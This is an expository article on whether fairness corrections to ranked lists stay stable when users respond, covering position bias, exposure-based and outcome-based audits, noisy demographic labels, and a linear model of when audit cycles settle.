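# Are fairness corrections to rankings stable when users respond?

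## The cycle of measuring, reordering and responding

Search engines, job boards, shops and music services show their results as ranked lists, and a place near the top is valuable to whoever holds it. Fair ranking is the branch of computer science that tries to distribute those places fairly among the people, sellers or artists on the list. The usual method is to compute a number that compares how the list treats two groups, then reorder the list until that number is acceptable. Users respond to the new order by clicking, hiring, buying, growing suspicious or going elsewhere, so when the platform measures again, it measures a population that its own correction has already affected. This cycle may settle at a fair or an unfair outcome, or it may never settle.

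### A hiring site over two audit rounds

On a site where recruiters search for candidates, a statistical model gives every candidate a ranking score for each search. The score estimates how likely the recruiter is to find that candidate relevant, and the site lists candidates from the highest score down. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) restates the standard result that sorting by score gives the searcher the most useful list whenever attention decreases further down the list. The model learns its scores from earlier clicks and messages.

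The candidates belong to two groups, A and B. An audit round is one pass of measuring, adjusting the order and observing users. In the first round, the operator computes a fairness parameter, the number that compares the two groups, and finds that B candidates appear low on the page although their scores are nearly as good as those of A candidates. The operator then moves the B candidates up. The correction strength (c) is how strongly this reordering favours group B.

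Recruiters now see different lists. Some contact whoever is at the top, as they always did, so B candidates get more messages. Others see unfamiliar profiles at the top and scroll further down than before. The model retrains on all of this behaviour. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) formally describes this cycle, in which the displayed list shapes the clicks and the clicks update the relevance estimates used to rank the next list.

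In the second round the operator finds that the gap has halved. The operator can't tell from that figure alone whether the correction was too weak or recruiters pushed back against it, but strengthens the correction anyway. Engineers would call the amount added for each unit of remaining gap the step size (k). Meanwhile, the model's scores have changed. If recruiters were glad to meet the B candidates, the retrained model scores those candidates higher, and the old correction is now stronger than it needs to be. If recruiters skipped them, their scores have dropped and the correction is too weak. The user response (r) is the change, one round later, in the gap that would exist without any correction, for each unit of correction applied. It is positive when users counteract the correction and negative when they reinforce it.

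### Position bias and exposure

This cycle depends on position bias, the tendency of users to give more attention to higher positions regardless of which items are there. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) randomly shuffled some of the recommendations in two services, Sowiport and JabRef, so that quality could not explain which item came first. In JabRef, the top slot drew clicks 1.276% of the time, compared with 0.683% expected without bias. The position effect (δ), the proportional gain in clicks from a higher slot with the item unchanged, was 87% in JabRef and 53% in Sowiport.

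Exposure is the attention an item can expect to get from its position in a ranking, and an audit can add it up. Each position is usually weighted by 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 for the first four ranks. Suppose a search returns two candidates from each of two groups, A and B, and both A candidates score slightly higher.

| Order shown | Mean exposure, A | Mean exposure, B | Gap |
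|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| ABAB | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| ABBA | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| ABBA and BAAB in turn | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

No single order closes the gap, because the group in the first slot gets a weight of 1 there, and even if its other slot is the weakest, its total is 1.43 out of 2.56, more than half. Alternating two lists closes it exactly. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) builds a method on this observation. Attention drops steeply down a page while relevance may barely drop, so the method requires only that the attention each person accumulates over a series of lists be proportional to their accumulated relevance. A candidate who gets too little attention in one list is placed higher in a later one.

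The logarithmic weights are a convention, though, and real pages differ. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a randomised test at a marketplace for hiring professionals. The measured weights fell steeply over the first few places, were nearly flat lower down, and rose slightly at the bottom of the first page. Position bias was also much smaller than the company had estimated from non-randomised data. A site that takes its weights from its normal logs can therefore equalise the wrong quantity.

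### Three ways to reorder a list

One family of methods sets minimum shares at every depth of the list. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) derives the minimums from a statistical test, which compares the list with one filled by tossing a coin that picks the protected group with probability p for each slot. A list fails if, at any depth, the chance of the coin picking as few protected candidates as the list contains, or fewer, is at most some threshold, such as 10%. For p = 0.5, this threshold requires at least one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. (The full method lowers the threshold used at each depth, because a fair list is tested at many depths and could fail at one of them by chance.) To build a list, the algorithm sorts each group by score in a separate queue and fills the slots from the top. If the minimum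 for the next slot requires a protected candidate, it takes the best one. Otherwise it takes the best candidate from either queue.

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test on XING, a jobs platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for economists there returned one woman and then nine men. With p = 0.4, the list passes at first because a woman is at the top, but fails at the ninth place, where the rule requires two women.

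*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes DetGreedy, an algorithm developed at LinkedIn that needs no statistical test. It sets a desired share for each group and multiplies that share by the depth in the ranking, rounding down to get the group's minimum count and up to get its maximum. At each slot, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring candidate from the groups about to fall below their minimum. If there are no such groups, it picks the highest-scoring candidate from any group still under its maximum.

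These rules can produce different rankings from the same four-candidate search. With equal target shares, DetGreedy changes AABB to ABAB, which reduces the exposure gap from 0.35 to 0.22. FA\*IR leaves AABB unchanged, gap included, because two A's in a row is well within what a fair coin would produce. Each list is fair by the rule that produced it, but an auditor who measures exposure would flag both.

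A blunter method moves one group down by a fixed number of places. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) proposed it for music recommendation in *Break the Loop*, after interviewing nine artists, who agreed that platforms should promote women's music but wanted the change to be gradual. The correction strength λ is the number of places each male artist drops, so λ = 0 means no correction. The rule does not take the gap into account, so someone has to apply it, measure the gap, and pick a new λ, which makes the audit cycle explicit.

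The remaining approach randomises the order. Singh and Joachims replace the single order with a table that gives each candidate's probability of appearing in each slot, where every row and column sums to 1. The searcher's expected benefit and each group's mean exposure are both linear functions of that table, so a standard linear program can find the most useful table that satisfies an exposure constraint. A second step splits the table into a weighted mixture of ordinary orders, and the site draws one at random for each visitor. Showing ABBA to half of recruiters and BAAB to the other half is a mixture of this kind.

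Singh and Joachims give an example with six applicants, three men followed by three women, in which the groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03. When the applicants are sorted by score, the men receive an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, about 45% less. (They report 30%, but their weights do not produce that figure.) Equalising exposure barely reduces the ranking's usefulness to the employer, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. But the constraint ignores relevance. If the women's relevance were close to zero, the program would return the same mixture, and roughly every second candidate on the page would be useless to the employer. For such cases, Singh and Joachims offer constraints that make exposure, or expected clicks, proportional to each group's relevance. The choice of constraint sets the target for the cycle, but which target is right is a separate question from whether the cycle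 settles.

### How users respond

These procedures take the scores, the position weights and the users as given. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field. Most of the work they survey defines fairness for one list at one moment, or adds it up over several lists as if nothing happened in between. They argue that this leaves out the difference between being seen and benefiting, the way early popularity compounds, strategic behaviour by the people on the list, and errors in the estimates. They add that nobody has shown in practice that constant rebalancing overcomes the advantage of early exposure, and that early evidence suggests it does not. The criticism still applies to some new work. *The Attention Market* (2026), which recasts fair re-ranking as a problem of market equilibrium, lists among its limitations that the theory covers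 only static settings.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use the language of dynamical systems, the mathematics of processes whose outputs become their later inputs. They divide automated decisions into stages and name a feedback loop for each stage that a decision can alter. Sampling loops change who turns up, individual loops change what those people are like, feature loops change what the system observes about them, outcome loops change what happens to them, and model loops change what the model learns. They reviewed 27 papers and found no example outside this scheme. Each loop has a counterpart on the hiring site.

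Attention and trust come first because they act immediately. Recruiters look at the top of the list and also trust it. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes this trust bias as a tendency to judge top-ranked items relevant even when the information displayed suggests otherwise. In the standard model, the probability of a click is the item's relevance multiplied by one number for the slot, plus a second number that the slot adds regardless of relevance. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the same formula also covers plain position bias (the second number is zero) and lists too long for anyone to finish (both numbers are zero past some rank). When a site records such clicks as evidence of quality, it creates an outcome loop, because the slot has altered the outcome that the model will learn from.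 Recruiters may also stop trusting the order if they come to feel that it no longer reflects their needs, and each place that a correction moves a candidate up then brings less extra attention than before.

Users also choose among what they have seen. Patro and colleagues point to discrimination by employers that persists when exposure is equal. In that case, moving B candidates up produces more views but few extra interviews. User choice also matters in simulations, where the researcher has to assume a rule for it. *It's Not You, It's Me* (2024), which studies gender in music recommendation, varies both that rule and the re-ranking method. Users' choices then feed the model loop, because the site gets data only about candidates it has shown. An outcome test compares how often each group succeeds once selected. Whether it can detect discrimination under these conditions is a separate problem.

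Beliefs and tastes move more slowly. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a simple version of the individual loop, in which a user's interest in a topic lies between 0 and 1. The system shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each showing moves the user's interest part of the way towards that content. If each showing closes a tenth of the distance, users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.64 and 0.36 after two steps and keep moving apart. In their simulation, showing random content one time in five kept opinions away from the extremes but reduced engagement. On a hiring site, the user response could be negative if recruiters drop a prejudice after meeting good B candidates, or positive if they resent the new lists and become more prejudiced.

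People can also leave, or never join. One artist whom Ferraro and colleagues interviewed feared that after an abrupt change "the users could perceive it as something bad and leave the platform." Candidates leave too. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), about two-sided matching services, argues that people do not stay just because their exposure meets a fairness target. The target helps only where it coincides with what keeps them active. Departures and arrivals change whom the next audit can measure, which is the sampling loop.

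Finally, candidates respond to being ranked. A candidate may take a course and become better qualified (an individual loop) or rewrite a profile and only look better qualified (a feature loop). Pagan and colleagues call either loop "adversarial" when people act strategically to get a better decision, without implying malice. Fairness rules can also be exploited. Patro and colleagues describe providers who post near-duplicates of the same listing, because a rule that guarantees every listing some benefit gives that benefit to each copy.

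### Four things that "stable" can mean

In dynamical systems, a stable process converges to an equilibrium, and an unstable one oscillates or grows without limit. Pagan and colleagues warn against inferring stability from the direction of the feedback, because a loop that counteracts changes can still oscillate, and one that amplifies them can level off. The conditions for convergence are a mathematical question, but "the correction is stable" can mean at least four things on the hiring site, and one can easily be true while another is false.

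Stability may mean only that the measured number has stopped changing. For example, the gap could be 0.1 in every audit even though the operator strengthens the correction each round, because recruiters offset each increase.

Stability may also mean that the correction has stopped changing. If the ranking and the users' behaviour have stopped changing too, the site has reached a fixed point, a state that the next audit round leaves unchanged. Similarly, a rule that a platform repeatedly re-chooses from fresh data is performatively stable if it is still the best choice on the data its own use produces. Neither definition requires fairness. A correction can also stop because every B candidate already ranks above every A candidate, even if a gap in interviews remains.

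The operator probably wants the gap to stay at its target. This goal needs a timescale because, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out, fairness in every single list and fairness over a longer period are different demands. The goal can be met even if the correction can never be switched off, just as a room can be kept warm by a heater that has to keep running.

In the most demanding sense, a correction is stable if the fair outcome remains after the correction ends. This requires a change in something the ranking depends on, such as the scores, the recruiters' beliefs or the mix of people on the site. The researchers who developed the λ method reported in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, that their simulated recommender began to place women higher even before the re-ranking step. This is the right kind of change, because users moved in the same direction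 as the correction. However, the re-ranking was still running, and only switching it off would show whether the gain lasts.

A cycle can also be stable and unfair. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, 504 of them in a group that was on average less interested in the content. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers resembled the users already there. After 10,000 steps, that group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed near that level. An audit of the remaining users might well find nothing wrong, because it would not include those who had left. Feedback can also correct errors. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, and repeated observation reduced that error to about zero.

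*The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) describes a more extreme case, on a platform where users follow content creators. Once every user has settled on the same two creators, no recommendation rule can change that, and a third creator who missed out early remains excluded. An operator who began auditing at that point could measure the unfairness accurately in every round but could not reduce it by reordering.

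## What an audit measures when position affects behaviour

An exposure audit examines the list itself and needs no data about users, so its result stays the same if recruiters scroll further, lose trust in the list or stop reading it. An outcome audit examines what users did with the list, using clicks, messages or applications. Its result changes when their behaviour changes, even if the only cause was the operator reordering the list.

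Exposure audits depend heavily on how much attention they assume each position gets. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, thought the usual logarithmic weights unrealistic for long lists, so for lists of 300 people they used a curve on which each position gets 1.5% less attention than the one above it. If two A candidates are ranked above two B candidates, the B candidates get 57% as much exposure as the A candidates under logarithmic weights and 97% under the 1.5% curve. An auditor who has not observed how recruiters behave could therefore report either a serious gap or almost none.

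Outcome audits avoid this guess, but their results depend on other people's decisions. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, distinguish an opportunity, such as a slot in a list, from an outcome, such as an accepted invitation. A platform fully controls the opportunities it gives, but outcomes also depend on what its members do.

### Why average outcomes mislead

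The obvious outcome audit compares how well each group does on average. Yu and Saint-Jacques show why this fails, using an employer who hires everyone with at least a 0.6 chance of doing the job well. One group supplies four hires, with chances of 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.75. The other supplies twelve, with four at 0.6, five at 0.8 and three at 1, which average 0.78. The averages differ even though the employer applied the same rule to everyone.

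Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The averages include people who were never close calls, and groups differ in how many of these people they have. Gary Becker's 1957 outcome test therefore compares only the least qualified people accepted from each group. In this example, the least qualified hires from both groups have a chance of 0.6, so the employer passes the test.

### The swap test for ranked lists

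A ranked list has no cut-off, so it has no "least qualified person accepted". *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) instead considers swapping candidates' positions. It defines a ranker as unbiased if the ranker maximises the expected weighted sum of outcomes, where the weights fall with rank and group membership plays no part. Such a ranker sorts candidates by expected outcome.

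Take a higher slot a and a lower slot b, with weights w_a and w_b and outcomes Y_a and Y_b. Suppose for now that a candidate's outcome does not depend on their slot. Exchanging the two candidates leaves every other term in the sum alone, so the sum changes by

(w_a − w_b) × (Y_b − Y_a).

The first factor is positive. Now look only at lists with one particular pattern of groups, say a woman in slot a and a man in slot b. If Y_b is larger than Y_a on average in those lists, the ranker could have done better by following a crude rule: whenever this pattern comes up, reverse the two. An unbiased ranker would already have used that information. So for every pattern of groups,

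E[Y_a − Y_b] ≥ 0.

The auditor needs only the groups and outcomes by rank, and never sees the scores or the features behind them. Checking neighbouring slots is enough, because adding the inequality for slots 1 and 2 to the one for slots 2 and 3 gives the one for slots 1 and 3.

Roth and colleagues also prove that these inequalities are all that such an auditor can test. If they all hold, an unbiased ranker acting on some hidden information could have produced exactly the same data. A pass therefore shows only that the ranker could be unbiased.

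Whether an audit detects bias also depends on how close neighbouring candidates are. Suppose a ranker secretly subtracts 0.05 from every B candidate's expected outcome before sorting. If a list has 11 candidates with expected outcomes scattered evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by about 0.08 on average. An A candidate directly above a B candidate is then still slightly better on average, so the auditor finds no violation. With 100 candidates, the average difference shrinks to about 0.01, and the same penalty produces a clear violation.

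The test needs a change when position itself affects outcomes. Suppose the higher slot multiplies a candidate's clicks by 1 + δ, where δ is the position effect. (Roth and colleagues write γ.) After a swap, the lower candidate would get (1+δ)Y_b clicks and the higher one Y_a/(1+δ). The total rises only if (1+δ)Y_b is greater than Y_a, so the condition for an unbiased ranker becomes

E[Y_a − (1+δ)Y_b] ≥ 0.

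This compares the clicks the higher candidate got with the clicks the lower one would have got in the same slot. The auditor has to know δ, which Roth and colleagues suggest estimating from an experiment that randomises the order.

### The InstaJobs validation

Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notifies members about new job postings. It scores members by how likely they are to apply and to attract a recruiter's attention, and notifies everyone above a threshold. For about 193,000 jobs, the researchers listed the top 11 notified members in order of score, which gave ten pairs of neighbouring ranks.

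Where a woman was directly above a man, the man had the better outcome on average at all ten ranks, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. The joint p-value was 0.00042 for these pairs and 0.028 for all pairs, including those of the same gender. Where a man was directly above a woman, the man again did better. The algorithm was therefore underestimating men. The researchers also had the scores, and confirmed that men had better outcomes than women with the same score.

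Yu and Saint-Jacques calculated that sending the same number of notifications according to corrected scores would have moved some from women to men and raised the total outcome by almost 1%. The algorithm's own error favoured women, which would have surprised an operator who expected to find them at a disadvantage.

Women may still have been at a disadvantage on the site. The outcome includes recruiters' decisions, so if recruiters pass over qualified women, those women have lower outcomes, and a ranker that places them lower passes the audit. Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this deliberately because they want to measure only the bias the algorithm adds, and they argue that reallocating notifications will not make recruiters less prejudiced. They also leave out what happens when a platform retrains the algorithm on its own results, which could carry recruiters' prejudice into the next ranking.

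LinkedIn has since retired the version of InstaJobs in the study. More importantly for ranked pages, the data had no position bias, because members received notifications and never saw the list that the researchers built. The study is good evidence for the basic inequality, but it did not test the version with δ.

### Two equal candidates

A small example shows how much depends on δ. Recruiters see two equally good candidates in neighbouring slots. Whichever is on top gets 13 clicks and the other gets 10, so the true δ is 0.3. The auditor swaps the candidates after finding a violation and otherwise leaves them alone.

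| δ the auditor assumes | Y_a − (1+δ)Y_b, in either order | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 − 10 = 3 | Pass; whoever came first stays first |
| 0.3 | 13 − 13 = 0 | Pass; the auditor knows that either order is fine |
| 0.5 | 13 − 15 = −2 | Violation; the auditor swaps them, and swaps them back next round |

The auditor who assumes 0 gets a perfectly stable result, but one candidate gets 30% more clicks forever only because they started on top. If the auditor assumes 0.5, the result is never stable and every round shows a violation. The candidates are treated more fairly in this second case, though, because each spends half the time on top and averages 11.5 clicks.

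Few real pairs of candidates are exactly equal in quality, but the same thing happens when they are close. With an assumed δ of 0, the auditor notices that the candidate in the second slot is better only if the difference is more than 30%. With an assumed δ of 0.5, the auditor keeps swapping any two candidates whose quality differs by less than about 15%, and the worse one is on top half the time.

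Candidates ranked too low for anyone to see have an outcome of 0. Multiplying 0 by (1 + δ) still gives 0, so no value of δ helps them, and an excellent candidate far down the list can never produce a violation. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) calls this problem item-selection bias.

### Reordering can change δ

So far δ has been a constant, but it depends on how users behave, including how much they trust the ranking. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) writes the click model with two numbers per slot as αR + β, where R is the candidate's relevance and β comes from trust. Suppose R is 0.2, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.03 in the top slot and α = 0.45 and β = 0.01 in the second. These invented values give 13 and 10 clicks per 100 views, as before.

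A correction can make a sound audit faulty, even when the candidates stay the same, by changing how recruiters respond to position. Suppose the operator reorders the list and the top slot itself then attracts fewer clicks. If β in that slot drops from 0.03 to 0.01, the slot gets 11 clicks and the true δ is 0.1. An auditor who still uses 0.3, which was correct one round ago, calculates 11 − 13 = −2, finds a violation and begins the endless swapping. If recruiters instead like the new lists and trust them more, the top slot might get 15 clicks. The same auditor then calculates 15 − 13 = 2 and passes whichever order is in place.

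The problem could get worse if the swapping annoys recruiters. Trust would drop further, and the outdated δ would produce false violations between candidates further apart in quality. Whether real users react this way is an empirical question.

In the model, δ also depends on a candidate's relevance. With the original numbers, δ is 0.45 at relevance 0.1 but only 0.21 at relevance 0.4, because the bonus from trust is a larger share of a weak candidate's clicks. A correction that brings different candidates to the top can therefore change the average δ even if trust stays the same.

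The remedy is to re-estimate δ in each audit round, using a small share of searches in which adjacent candidates are ordered at random. Collins and colleagues used this kind of shuffling on live systems. If δ is the same for both candidates and each is on top half the time, total clicks in the top slot divided by total clicks in the second equal 1 + δ, regardless of which candidate is better. This takes a lot of traffic. At 13 clicks per 100 views in the top slot and 10 in the second, 10,000 randomised views would still leave a 95% interval for δ of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Pooling several rounds would narrow the interval, but it would also mix in users who were responding to a different ranking.

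An auditor can't replace measuring clicks with asking people how much they trust the results, because position might affect clicks without affecting trust. In the three experiments in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), participants clicked more on accurate results in higher positions but did not rate them as more trustworthy.

### Matched-pair calibration

An auditor who has the ranking scores can do better than the inequality. In *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, a paper from Meta, Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023) compare only candidates with nearly equal scores. For a group g, they collect pairs from the same search in which the candidate from g scores slightly lower than a candidate from outside g. They then average the g candidate's outcome minus the other's across these pairs.

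A ranker that gives two candidates almost the same score rates them as nearly equal, so their outcomes should be nearly equal too. The auditor can test this, and comparing only close calls keeps the other candidates from hiding a small bias. A positive average difference in outcome means that the ranker undervalues g. Assuming that differences in outcome depend only on differences in score, Korevaar and colleagues prove that if the average is positive at every score gap below some amount, adding that amount to g's scores improves the ranking by its own objective. This gives the operator some guidance on the size of the next correction as well as its direction.

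Comparing items within one search matters because a model can have accurate scores for each group overall and still rank unfairly. Korevaar and colleagues simulate two types of search and two types of item. At the same score, type 1 items are more relevant than type 2 items in both types of search. But type 1 items appear mostly in searches where the scores are too high for both types of item, and type 2 items appear mostly in searches where the scores are too low. These errors cancel overall, so the bias is visible only when matched pairs from the same search are compared.

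The method was also tested on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, with genres as the groups. Documentaries had outcomes 0.278 higher than films with slightly better scores. Raising every documentary's score by a third of a standard deviation reduced the gap to 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero, and had no measurable effect on the quality of the ranking. The result is encouraging for a single correction, but the ratings already existed, so viewers could not respond to the new order.

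Position effects can also distort this test. In the two-candidate example, the candidate with the slightly lower score is in the second slot and gets 10 clicks against 13, so whichever group is second looks overvalued by 3 clicks. Korevaar and colleagues suggest comparing only neighbouring candidates and including pairs in both orders. The position effect then cancels if each group is on top equally often.

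A correction can upset that balance. Suppose the operator boosts group B but still matches candidates on their original scores, and B now ranks higher in 80% of near-ties. B candidates equal to their matches would appear undervalued by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 clicks. The operator would boost them further, and the next audit would show a larger gap. The operator can avoid this by matching on the boosted scores or adjusting for a fresh estimate of δ.

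### Errors in group membership

All these audits require the operator to know who belongs to which group, but it often has to guess. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members, all of whom volunteered it. For the rest, the company estimates probabilities from surname and location using a common method called BISG.

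*Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four applicants, ranked Bob, Charles, Alicia and Clair. Both men are above both women. If a model mistakes Charles for a woman and Clair for a man, the auditor sees a man, two women and a man, which looks balanced. In general, the guessed labels and the scores are not enough to tell a perfectly fair ranking from a maximally unfair one. For example, if the model labels everyone in the bottom half as a woman, the data would look the same whether those labels were exactly right or meaningless.

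The auditor can recover the true figure by making assumptions about the errors. Suppose the groups are equally large and the model mislabels 20% of each, regardless of score. The measured difference in how often each group comes first in a random pair is then 60% of the true difference. The operator bases the next correction on this smaller gap and applies it using the same faulty labels, which shifts the real groups relative to each other by only 60% of the intended amount. The correction therefore has 36% of the effect it would have with accurate labels. Repeated corrections close the gap more slowly as a result, but a measured gap of zero still means a true gap of zero.

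Labelling errors do more damage when they depend on who people are. Ghosh and colleagues fed guessed demographic labels into a LinkedIn re-ranking algorithm, a relative of DetGreedy, and applied it to lists of chess players, startup founders and equestrian athletes. On the chess list, re-ranking with labels from one name-based model made the ranking less fair than the original. The model had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, so the algorithm counted them towards the Hispanic share, and the actual Hispanic men ended up with less representation than before. On the founders list, another model failed to label three high-scoring Black men as Black, so the algorithm made up the apparent shortage by moving two low-scoring Black men almost to the top.

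Overall results for the equestrian list were closer to those from correct labels, although some groups still lost out. The standard measure of ranking quality hardly changed in any of the three cases, so it would not have alerted the operator. More audit rounds would not help either, because a model that mislabels a surname once will mislabel it every time. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed labels for re-ranking unless they are extremely accurate.

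Other researchers try to make the correction tolerate errors in group labels. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, build uncertainty about the labels into the re-ranking algorithm and report fairer rankings than existing methods. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) instead randomises the order without using group labels, and finds that this compares well with label-based methods when the labels are noisy.

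*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows that auditors miss real skew in ad delivery when they ignore errors in the inferred demographic labels, and it derives an adjustment from the known error rates. Meta uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of an advert's audience and adjusts delivery accordingly, but Imana and colleagues could not establish whether its system allows for errors in those estimates.

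LinkedIn now runs the swap test in production, using probabilities of group membership in place of labels. Each pair of neighbours counts towards "A above B" in proportion to the probability that the first is in A times the probability that the second is in B. In one such audit of a system that ranks members, Osoba and colleagues compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant violation in the top six ranks.

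This is weak evidence that the ranking is fair, because several features of the test make a pass more likely. Uncertainty about which group each member belongs to pulls measured differences towards zero, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge. If every member had a 50% chance of being in each group, "A above B" and "B above A" would give identical figures for any ranking. The confidence intervals leave out errors in these probabilities, and the method assumes that the groups of neighbouring members are independent, although a ranking model may well place similar people together. The published formula also has no term for position. Unless LinkedIn adjusts the outcomes beforehand, it has the same problem as the auditor who assumed that δ was 0.

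## Mathematical conditions for the cycle to settle

Whether an audit cycle settles depends on how strongly the correction works, how much the operator changes it each round, and how users respond. In a small linear model, this dependence can be calculated exactly. The model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that users respond in proportion to a correction, which real users may not do.

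### A linear model of the cycle

Let b_t be the gap that would exist in round t without any correction, c_t the correction strength, and s the immediate effect of one unit of correction. The audit measures

m_t = b_t − s·c_t.

The operator then adds k units of correction for each unit of measured gap, and users respond one round later to the correction they have just seen:

c_(t+1) = c_t + k·m_t

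b_(t+1) = b_0 + r·c_t

Here k is the step size, r is the user response and b_0 is the original gap. The cycle starts with no correction, so c_0 = 0.

At a fixed point the correction no longer changes, so the measured gap must be zero, which means b = s·c. The users' response also requires b = b_0 + r·c. Together these give

c* = b_0/(s − r).

If users counteract the correction, r is positive and the denominator shrinks, so the platform needs a stronger correction to close the same gap.

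The cycle may never reach this point. Combining the three equations gives a rule for the gap alone:

m_(t+1) = (1 − ks)·m_t + kr·m_(t−1).

The first term is what remains of the gap after the operator's latest change. The second is the users' reaction to the change before that. Substituting m_t = λ^t gives the quadratic equation λ² = (1 − ks)λ + kr, and the gap dies away from any starting point exactly when both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. This holds under three conditions:

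- r < s. Otherwise users eventually undo at least as much as the correction achieves.
- k(s + r) < 2. Otherwise the operator overshoots, and the overshoots never die out.
- k|r| < 1. For positive r this follows from the other two conditions, so it matters only when users move with the correction.

The table shows the measured gap for b_0 = 0.20 and s = 1.

| k | r | 1st audit | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Result |
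|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.000 | Settles at c* = 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.013 | Settles at c* = 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.200 | −0.100 | 0.170 | −0.145 | −0.228 | Oscillates ever more widely |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.228 | Correction grows without limit |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.015 | 0.000 | Settles at c* = 0.14 |

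With k = 0.5, the gap always halves by the second audit because users have not yet responded to the correction. This is why the operator of the hiring site could not interpret that figure. In the third audit, however, a gap of 0.09 means that users are pushing back, and a gap of 0.01 means that they are helping.

With a step of k = 1.5, the cycle would settle if users did not respond, since each overshoot would be half the size of the last. A user response of 0.4 lowers the largest safe step from 2 to about 1.43, so a step of 1.5 now makes the overshoot grow every round.

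With r = 1.2, no positive step size makes the cycle settle, because each unit of correction removes one unit of the gap immediately but adds 1.2 units a round later. The operator sees a positive gap at every audit and keeps strengthening the correction, when weakening it would work better. By the tenth audit, the correction has reached 0.79 and the gap is larger than it was at the start. On a real page, the correction would have no further effect once every B candidate ranked above every A candidate.

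Users who help can also destabilise the cycle, because their help arrives late. If r = −1.2 and k = 1, the first correction closes the gap completely. The users then respond, and at the next audit the gap is −0.24, in favour of group B. The operator reverses the correction, the users reverse their response, and two audits later the gap is 0.29. Halving the step size would make this cycle settle.

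In this model, no fair outcome lasts after the correction stops. If the operator sets c to zero, the gap returns to b_0 one round later, because users respond only to the latest correction. Studying whether a fair outcome can last without correction requires a model with memory, such as an urn model of connection recommendations or a model in which employers update their beliefs and workers invest in skills.

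### Noise and bias in the audit

Real audits use samples, so the measured gap contains random error. Suppose this error has variance σ² and is independent from round to round. If r = 0, the correction follows

c_(t+1) = (1 − ks)·c_t + k·b_0 + k·(error).

In the long run its variance must be the same before and after each round. Solving for that value gives

kσ²/(s(2 − ks)).

Audit error therefore keeps the correction moving, even when users do not react. If s = 1 and the audit's standard error is 0.05, the true gap keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for k = 0.5 and 0.09 for k = 1.5. A step of k = 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.01, but the original gap then takes almost seven rounds to halve instead of one.

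Users who push back amplify the noise. At k = 0.5, a response of 0.4 raises the variance of the correction from 0.33σ² to 0.43σ². With a standard error of 0.05, the operator also could not reliably distinguish a third audit result of 0.09 from one of 0.05, and so could not reliably tell whether users were responding. Repeating the cycle helps only if the operator makes the same changes many times or observes them for long enough.

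A constant bias in the audit changes where the cycle settles but not the conditions for settling. If every audit overstates the gap by 0.05, the cycle settles where the measured gap is zero and the true gap is −0.05. Since the cycle settles as reliably with this bias as without it, convergence is not evidence that the audit is accurate.

### Repeated retraining

Most platforms retrain a model with many parameters, but the linear model reduces these parameters to a single number. Perdomo and colleagues proposed a theory for the general case in 2020. They called it performative prediction because the predictions help produce the data the platform later uses to evaluate them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and restates its main theorem.

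The platform deploys a model with parameters θ_t, such as the weights that turn a profile into a score. The population responds, and the platform fits θ_(t+1) to the resulting data by minimising a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. The theorem uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data react. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. (The distance between two sets of data is how far one would have to move the points, on average, to turn one set into the other.)
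- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. The loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point.
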